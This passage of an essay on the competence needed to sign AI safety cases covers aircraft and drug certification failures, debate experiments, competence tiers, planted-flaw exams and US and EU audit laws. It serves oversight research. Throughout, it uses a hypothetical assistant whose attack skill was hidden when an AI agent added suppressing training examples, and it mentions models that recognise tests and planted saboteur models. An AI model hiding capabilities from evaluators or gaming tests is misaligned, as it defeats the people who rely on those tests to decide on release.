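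Regulators also expect to correct some of their decisions. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a further trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Approving a medicine on limited evidence is easier to defend when the company can withdraw it and prevent further harm. An AI developer can withdraw a model that gives bad advice, but withdrawal would come too late if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

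### What the regulators did not know about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had done so. The team reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

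The team concluded that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but the information reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do. During certification, MCAS changed from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, and Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments to match. Because the description of MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual, the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of it. Quartz's *Safety review finds lapses in FAA Boeing 737 Max approval* cites a Seattle Times report that several FAA engineers who had evaluated the earlier version were surprised to learn, after the first crash, how powerful MCAS had become.

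An excellent judge of evidence could have read an assessment of the earlier version and found that its claims, calculations and tests all agreed, because they all described the system before Boeing changed it. To ask whether MCAS could now move the stabiliser further, the judge would first have needed to know that MCAS existed and what it moved.

Knowledge of aircraft would also have helped the reader see why the answer mattered. Aircraft normally use the stabiliser for trim, which keeps them balanced without constant pressure on the controls. MCAS used it to change how the pilot's control column felt. The regulations had never accounted for this use, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal document for resolving such questions. The team thought this would probably have revealed that the stabiliser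 could overpower the elevator, the tail surface with which pilots raise and lower the nose.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that any good judge of evidence asks what has changed since an assessment. That question might well have exposed the problem, but it works only if someone answers it fully and someone else can pick out the dangerous change from the others. The 737 MAX also had new engines, new wingtips and electronically controlled spoilers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that some FAA engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

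A signatory skilled in judging evidence could have caught a different weakness. Boeing appears to have assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise an MCAS malfunction and three more to respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. If a pilot took eight seconds, it would move about twice as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind these times, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. A signatory could have asked what evidence supported the four-second assumption without knowing the aircraft's design.

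Another doubtful number was harder to spot. Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Its safety assessment combined the probability of a system failure with a figure of one in 1,000 for the aircraft being in certain flying conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed the one in 1,000 came from guidance intended for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation. A careful reader might have asked where the figure came from, but would have needed to know the guidance well to see that Boeing had misused it.

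The case doesn't show that design knowledge is enough, either. Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did and still got it wrong, much as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod. The FAA had also delegated many of its approvals to Boeing employees, and the team heard reports of undue pressure on them. The team's success in finding faults is weak evidence of what reviewers could have found beforehand, because the crashes had already directed attention to MCAS. The team was also supposed to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but it had no maintenance experts, so it rightly made no judgement, which left the question unanswered.

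### Judging between AI systems that argue

If signatories don't know what to ask, two better-informed parties could argue in front of them, each with a reason to point out what the other has left out. Khan and colleagues tested this with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who could not read the story chose between the answers.

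| Judge | Correct without a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 76% |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the judges had little success on their own, but they did well after hearing both sides. This is good evidence that people can judge a dispute without knowing everything behind it. If a signatory judged both safe and unsafe models as accurately as the human judges answered their questions, a verdict of "safe" would raise the signatory's confidence that a model was safe from 80% to about 97%.

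That is probably too optimistic for a safety case. Both debaters had read the whole story, and the judges could see which of their quotations came from it. To match those conditions for the office assistant, two debaters would need the complete training records, and the signatory would need a reliable way to check what they quoted. Debaters who had read only the safety case would not know about the suppressed skill and could not argue about it.

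Results on other tasks also suggest that how much debate helps a judge depends heavily on what the debaters know. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks where both had the same information.

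Signatories may also have made up their minds before they hear any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested human judges with strong existing beliefs about Covid-19. The judges assessed factual claims after hearing either two opposing AI advisers or only one. They did about 10% better with two advisers, though sceptics gained less than judges with mainstream views. Overall, the judges were right about 70% of the time, compared with 88% for Khan's judges on questions about stories. A manager who already expects a model to be safe may be more like Rahman's judges than Khan's.

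### Where each side is strongest

The argument for judging evidence without design knowledge is strongest when the outcome happens often enough to count, the system stays the same and the model can't improve its result by recognising a test. A randomised comparison of how often two versions of the office assistant leak passwords nearly meets these conditions. People who know a design can also miss unsupported assumptions that an outsider might question, such as the assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds.

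The critics' argument is strongest when the safety case leaves out the source of the danger. A signatory cannot learn from a likelihood ratio or a well-drawn argument that an engineer made MCAS more powerful or that an AI agent added examples to the training data. Someone has to know about the change, or know the technology well enough to look for it.

How much design knowledge the signatory needs also depends on whether they are refusing or approving a model. One unsupported claim is enough reason to refuse, and a person skilled in judging evidence can often find one without knowing the design. To approve the model, the signatory must also have good reason to think that the safety case omits nothing important, and for that they will usually need help from someone who knows how the developer built the model.

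## How could skill in judging evidence be defined, tested and required?

To appoint signatories for their skill in judging evidence, a developer would need a written standard and a fair way to test candidates against it. British guidance on safety work offers a reasonable pattern for the standard. Testing is harder because there is usually no way to establish whether a candidate who called a model safe was right. Some American states now have laws on who may audit AI developers, but these leave much of the detail open.

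### Three levels of competence

The Health and Safety Executive's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) covers everyone whose work on electronic control and protection systems can affect safety. The Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, leaves employers to choose or write their own competence criteria. It wants the criteria to allow "clear-cut assessment" and to be tried out first, for example in a pilot study. A certificate counts as evidence of competence but can't replace the employer's own assessment. An exam taken straight after a course may show only that the candidate has a good short-term memory.

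The ISA Working Group uses three levels of competence from related British guidance. A supervised practitioner knows enough to do the work under supervision. A practitioner has demonstrated experience and can work alone. An expert can also handle novel situations.

In *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, a message to a system safety mailing list, an engineer calls these levels unworkable. He or she argues that doing a task, teaching it, buying it as an informed customer and reviewing it are separate competencies, which people acquire and demonstrate in different ways. In AI, for example, an excellent interpretability researcher may be a poor reviewer of other people's findings. One answer is to grade each ability separately, as the Ministry of Defence's *S&EP Leaflet 17/2023 Templates* (2024) do by setting a minimum level for each competence in a post.

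A draft standard for AI signatories might look like this:

| Ability | Supervised practitioner | Practitioner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Checks the arithmetic, and whether the system tested is the one for release | Estimates how far a pass should raise confidence, allowing for a model that recognises tests | Notices when a new kind of model or test breaks the usual assumptions |
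| Interpretability findings | Asks for baselines, controls and miss rates | Judges how much a finding supports a particular claim | Judges a new method with no track record, and proposes an experiment that could discredit it |
| Arguments | Finds undefined terms and unsupported claims | Finds unstated assumptions and credible defeaters | Looks for hazards that the safety case leaves out |
| Design knowledge | Knows how developers usually train and test models | Knows which facts about training could change each conclusion | Knows how earlier models failed, and recognises an odd answer about training |

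A supervised practitioner could review a safety case but not sign it. A practitioner could sign for a model that differs little from an approved one and can do only limited harm. Only an expert could sign for any other model. Developers change their methods so often that most of the largest models would need an expert, and very few people may qualify as experts.

Competence in judging one kind of AI system may not carry over to another. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a programmer who is competent to write software for a car's engine but isn't fully competent to write it for the suspension without knowing the particular ways a suspension system can fail. Similarly, someone who has approved ten chatbots may know little about agents that work unsupervised for days.

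The Executive also wants each assessment to have an expiry date, because experienced people can fall behind without noticing. For people who sign AI safety cases, the date should probably depend on how fast training and testing methods change, so a five-year certificate would be hard to defend.

### The design knowledge that remains

Under this draft, a signatory would not need to know in advance how the developer built the model. They would need to understand training in general and obtain written answers to a few questions about this model:

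- Did the training data include the safety tests, or anything like them?
- Did training penalise the behaviour or reasoning that the tests look for?
- How many versions did the developer try, and how did it choose this one?
- What has changed since each test?
- Which of these answers came from an AI system, and who checked them?

Each answer should cite a record. If an engineer says that no training was aimed at network attacks, the signatory should ask how anyone knows. "We searched the training examples for such tasks, and here are the results" is a much better answer than "nobody remembers any". In the office assistant's case, such a search would have found the examples that suppressed the skill.

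Outsiders would struggle to answer even the first question. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A signatory who works for the developer can demand the answer, if someone has kept the data.

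### When a signatory should refuse to decide

A signatory who refuses to approve a safety case has judged it inadequate, while one who refuses to decide is saying that they lack the competence or information to judge it. The model stays unreleased either way, but after a refusal to approve, the developer needs better evidence or a safer model. After a refusal to decide, it needs another signatory, another specialist or a missing record.

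Existing British guidance supports a duty to refuse. The Health and Safety Executive tells employers not to give people safety work for which nobody has assessed them as competent, and to empower them to turn it down. The ISA Working Group expects assessors to say so promptly if they don't have enough time or resources. For AI, the signatory should refuse to decide if:

- nobody can answer one of the questions about training, and the answer could change the conclusion;
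- the developer won't let the signatory, or a specialist the signatory trusts, see the evidence for an essential claim;
- specialists disagree on an essential technical point that the signatory can't judge;
- the model is of a kind on which nobody has tested the signatory's competence;
- the deadline leaves too little time to read the evidence.

The rule about unseen evidence resembles a proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues for research papers. They sort safety claims by whether the evidence is public, available only to confidential reviewers, or too sensitive even for those reviewers. Claims in the last group, such as those that rest on live tests of whether a model can help with weapons, may appear in a paper as background but can't support a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. They wrote the rule for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and say they are not addressing how companies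 deploy models. The rule would still make sense for a signatory, who has even more reason than a conference reviewer to ask for the evidence.

The rule about unanswered questions could stop many releases if AI agents had done most of the building. It would not affect claims that don't depend on training, such as those based on the lack of a network connection. For claims that do depend on training, the rule would give the developer a strong incentive to keep good records.

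Even if signatories have a duty to refuse when they can't judge a safety case, a manager may respond to a refusal by asking others until one agrees to sign. The refusal and its reasons should therefore stay attached to the safety case, so that the next signatory has to explain what has changed.

### Planting flaws in safety cases

Assessors of safety staff mostly look at what people have done. Under the ISA Working Group's framework, candidates support their claims with CVs, training records, qualifications, papers and committee work. The Ministry of Defence's *Guidance for SM Assignment Holders* (2024) adds a structured discussion, in which an evaluator who has seen the evidence asks how the candidate applies safety procedures and thinks about risk over a system's life. These methods can expose a candidate who knows very little, but they don't measure how many faults the candidate would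 find in a real safety case.

Examiners could measure this skill by writing flaws into a sound case. For the office assistant, they might replace a test report with one for an earlier version, or quote a lie detector's score without mentioning that the detector was tested on lies from its training set. They could also delete the paragraph about how training treated network attacks. To find that flaw, candidates must notice the gap and ask about it, so the exam should include a mock design team that answers truthfully but volunteers nothing.

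Suppose a candidate finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, or 70%. The score is only an estimate of the share they would find in a much longer test. If the flaws are independent and about equally hard, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the score, n is the number of flaws and z is 1.96. For 14 out of 20, it gives a range from 48% to 85%. The table shows how slowly the range narrows as the test gets longer.

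| Flaws found | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

The intervals for 14 and 17 flaws overlap a great deal, so a short test can't reliably show which of these two candidates is better. A pass mark is also unreliable. If it is set at 14, someone who would find 60% of flaws in the long run has a 25% chance of passing, and someone who would find 80% has about a 9% chance of failing. A test of 20 flaws can screen out very weak candidates, but examiners would need several long tests to rank good ones, and each test might take days.

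### Counting false alarms

A candidate can find every flaw by objecting to every step, so the examiners also have to count objections to sound steps. Suppose the safety case has 80 steps, of which 20 are flawed. Amy finds 14 of the flaws and objects to 6 of the 60 sound steps. Ben finds 18 flaws but objects to 30 sound steps.

If one step in ten is flawed in real safety cases, about 44% of Amy's objections would be correct, compared with 17% of Ben's, so engineers would soon learn to ignore Ben. Ben's approval of a step would be slightly more reliable than Amy's, because only 2.2% of the steps he accepts would be flawed, compared with 3.6% of hers. But he would object to more than half of the steps he read and would hardly ever approve a case. A developer might reasonably use Ben to search for problems and Amy to decide which of them matter.

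Examiners can miss real flaws too, so if several candidates object to the same step that the examiners thought was sound, the examiners should check it again before marking the objections as false alarms. Some of the safety cases should have no planted flaws, or candidates will learn that refusing to sign is always the right answer.

### Flaws nobody thought to plant

The main weakness of this test is that examiners can plant only flaws they already understand. A high score shows that a candidate can find known faults, such as missing controls and mismatched versions, but not that they would notice a kind of failure that no AI model has yet produced, which may be the kind that matters most. Candidates will also study past papers, and practising on hundreds of planted flaws may raise their scores more than it improves their judgment of evidence.

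Flaws that examiners plant reflect their own idea of what a flaw looks like. Using real mistakes could reduce this problem. For example, when METR questioned Anthropic about pressure on a model's written reasoning, Anthropic found that its first answer had been too reassuring. Examiners could give the original draft to candidates who haven't read METR's review and see whether they ask the same question. An exam like this could still include only flaws that somebody has already found.

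Candidates in an exam know there is something to find, so they are likely to read more suspiciously than they would in routine work with a release due the next day. A formal exam score therefore probably overstates how well a signatory will do on the job. An employer could instead plant flaws in routine work and reveal them before any real decision depended on them.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that plants flaws in AI safety cases to test whether reviewers find them. In the closest work, researchers planted problems in the models themselves, and an Anthropic researcher correctly picked out three saboteurs from five versions of Claude. That researcher could read transcripts and examine the models' behaviour, but a signatory may have only the developer's account of that behaviour. Finding faults in the account may take quite different skills.

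### Scoring forecasts

A signatory also has to judge how likely a claim is to be true. Examiners can test this by asking for probabilities and comparing them with what happens. They can't wait to see whether a model causes a catastrophe, but they can ask about outcomes that will be known sooner, such as whether the assistant will pass fewer than 5% of the attack tasks when outsiders repeat the test with tools, or whether the developer will have to correct its safety case within six months.

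One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight of them happen. The score is

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

Someone who gave each event a 99% chance would score about 0.20, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The candidate who answered 80% is also well calibrated, which means that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. But ten forecasts are too few to show this. Even for a perfectly calibrated candidate, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer of the ten events would happen.

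A candidate can be well calibrated without any skill in judging evidence. If 95 out of every 100 models are safe, a candidate who gives each one a 95% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated and gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.05, but hasn't identified a single unsafe model. Examiners should therefore use roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe models and check whether the candidate gives them different probabilities.

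Examiners could use existing models to test how well candidates judge interpretability findings. Sheshadri and colleagues' audit experiments used 56 models, each with a hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted. Examiners could mix such models with harmless ones and give candidates a file on each, containing test results, probe readings and an investigator's transcripts. Candidates would estimate the probability that each model had a hidden behaviour, and examiners would check the estimates against the known answers.

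The same exam could also test whether signatories need design knowledge. Examiners would give the training records to a randomly chosen half of the candidates and compare the two groups. If the records made little difference, that would be good evidence for requiring skill in judging evidence instead of design knowledge, at least for problems like the planted ones. If candidates with the records did much better, the gap would show how much a signatory loses without design knowledge.

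Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose candidates find 70% of the problems without the records and 80% with them. Each group would need about 290 attempts at finding a problem for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fifteen candidates per group, with 20 problems each, would be enough if every attempt were independent. But some candidates are better than others and some problems are harder, so the attempts wouldn't be independent and the trial would need more people.

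### Agreement between reviewers

Examiners could also have two people review the same safety cases without talking to each other. If they often reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is often wrong. If they agree, they may both be right or both have made the same mistake.

Even the amount of agreement can mislead, because reviewers will agree on some cases by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 70% of cases and agree on 80% of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

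The overlap between two reviewers' findings can give a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four remain. A small overlap suggests that many flaws are still hidden, as in the earlier exercise, where two readers found 15 different flaws and had only one in common.

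The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that the flaws are equally easy to find. Reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimated total too low. If neither reviewer knows that the training data has changed, their agreement won't reveal it.

All of these tests need competent examiners. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) recommends that anyone who judges an assessor's competence be competent to do so. The Health and Safety Executive likewise wants employers to assess their assessors regularly. The first examiners of AI signatories would have had no such exam to pass themselves, so other specialists would have to check the flaws they plant and their marking.

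### What current rules ask of outsiders

Current rules and proposals mostly concern people outside the developer who audit its conduct or test its models. They contain much less about the manager who approves a release.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the most demanding of the American laws, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

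Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the largest models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

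The lead auditor signs the final report and is therefore the closest legal equivalent of a safety case signatory. The Act requires the auditing organisation to have access to technical experts but doesn't require the lead auditor to be one, so Illinois has in effect divided the required competence between them. However, the lead auditor certifies whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety procedures and disclosure, not whether a model is safe. The developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model, but the audit and framework provisions set no qualifications for the people who decide whether to deploy it.

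California has come closer to asking for skill in judging evidence. Its SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations". According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate organisations with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the metrics and methods used in the assessment. Choosing the right metric would be a large part of a signatory's job under the draft standard. The agency will develop the criteria, with advice from working groups, and has until 1 January 2028 to act.

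An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, covered two kinds of audit. One would check whether a system complied with state law, and the other would assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The second is much more like judging a safety case. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An auditor can have all of these good qualities and still misread a test result.

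Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should know the relevant field of risk, such as biology or computer security, and be skilled at testing models. An evaluator can qualify without knowing how a particular developer trained its model. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, applies to organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Their auditors need to understand both AI and auditing, but they examine a company's procedures and don't decide whether its models are safe.

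In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for more than any of these rules do. They want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that several organisations could work together if none has all of it. Auditors would interview staff and examine model internals and training processes, with the extent of their access depending on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. Auditors could also choose their own measures of safety, which is hard to do well without good judgement of evidence.

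| Rule or proposal | What the outsider examines | What qualifies the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the state's safety law | Competence, access to technical experts, independence |
| California SB 813 | Risks of AI systems | Expertise in assessing risk and identifying methods |
| California AB 1405 | AI systems, as a registered auditor | Independence, transparency, integrity |
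| EU code of practice | Severe risks from a model | Skill in testing, knowledge of the risk, independence |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A company's AI management system | Knowledge of AI and auditing, impartiality |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A developer's systems and practices as a whole | Deep expertise in several fields, independence |

None of these rules requires individuals to pass a test like those described here. The closest is Brundage and colleagues' proposal for tiered accreditation with extra endorsements for specialists. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors. California's agency could include planted-flaw tests in its criteria for verification organisations before 2028.

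Detailed standards can also put people off. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* say that many people felt daunted by a detailed British code of practice on safety competence, first published in 2015. An AI standard that covered every method in use might have the same effect and would soon be out of date.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Signatories could get some of the design knowledge they lack from outside evaluators who work inside the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both commitments are voluntary.

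METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic gives some idea of what this kind of access can add. An evaluator who stayed permanently could also watch engineers and AI agents make decisions. If an agent added training examples that suppressed a skill, the evaluator could check the logs and ask about the examples that week, while someone might still remember the reason. A signatory who arrived six months later would be much less likely to find out.

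Working on site doesn't guarantee any of this. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) warn that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give anyone authority over it. In a 2025 international exercise, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks and translated and annotated data, but there is no record of them running the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues also studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access had partial independence at most.

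Embedded evaluators could end up in a similar position, because the developer owns nearly everything they need. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluators as those who can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence. They must also be able to run and repeat tests, and to keep working over time. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack lacked several of these freedoms. A signatory should give less weight to an embedded evaluator's report if the developer chose what the evaluator could look at.

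Evaluators may also lose their independence gradually by working alongside the people they judge. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditing job, in either direction. That would help with evaluators who hope to be hired, but not with those who have come to like and trust their colleagues. Replacing evaluators every year or two might help with the second group, though each one who left would take some design knowledge with them. The ISA Working Group prefers to keep the same assessor for a whole project where possible, and expects long projects to plan for a successor. An AI developer could overlap the old and new evaluators for a few months, so that the first can explain the model's history to the second.
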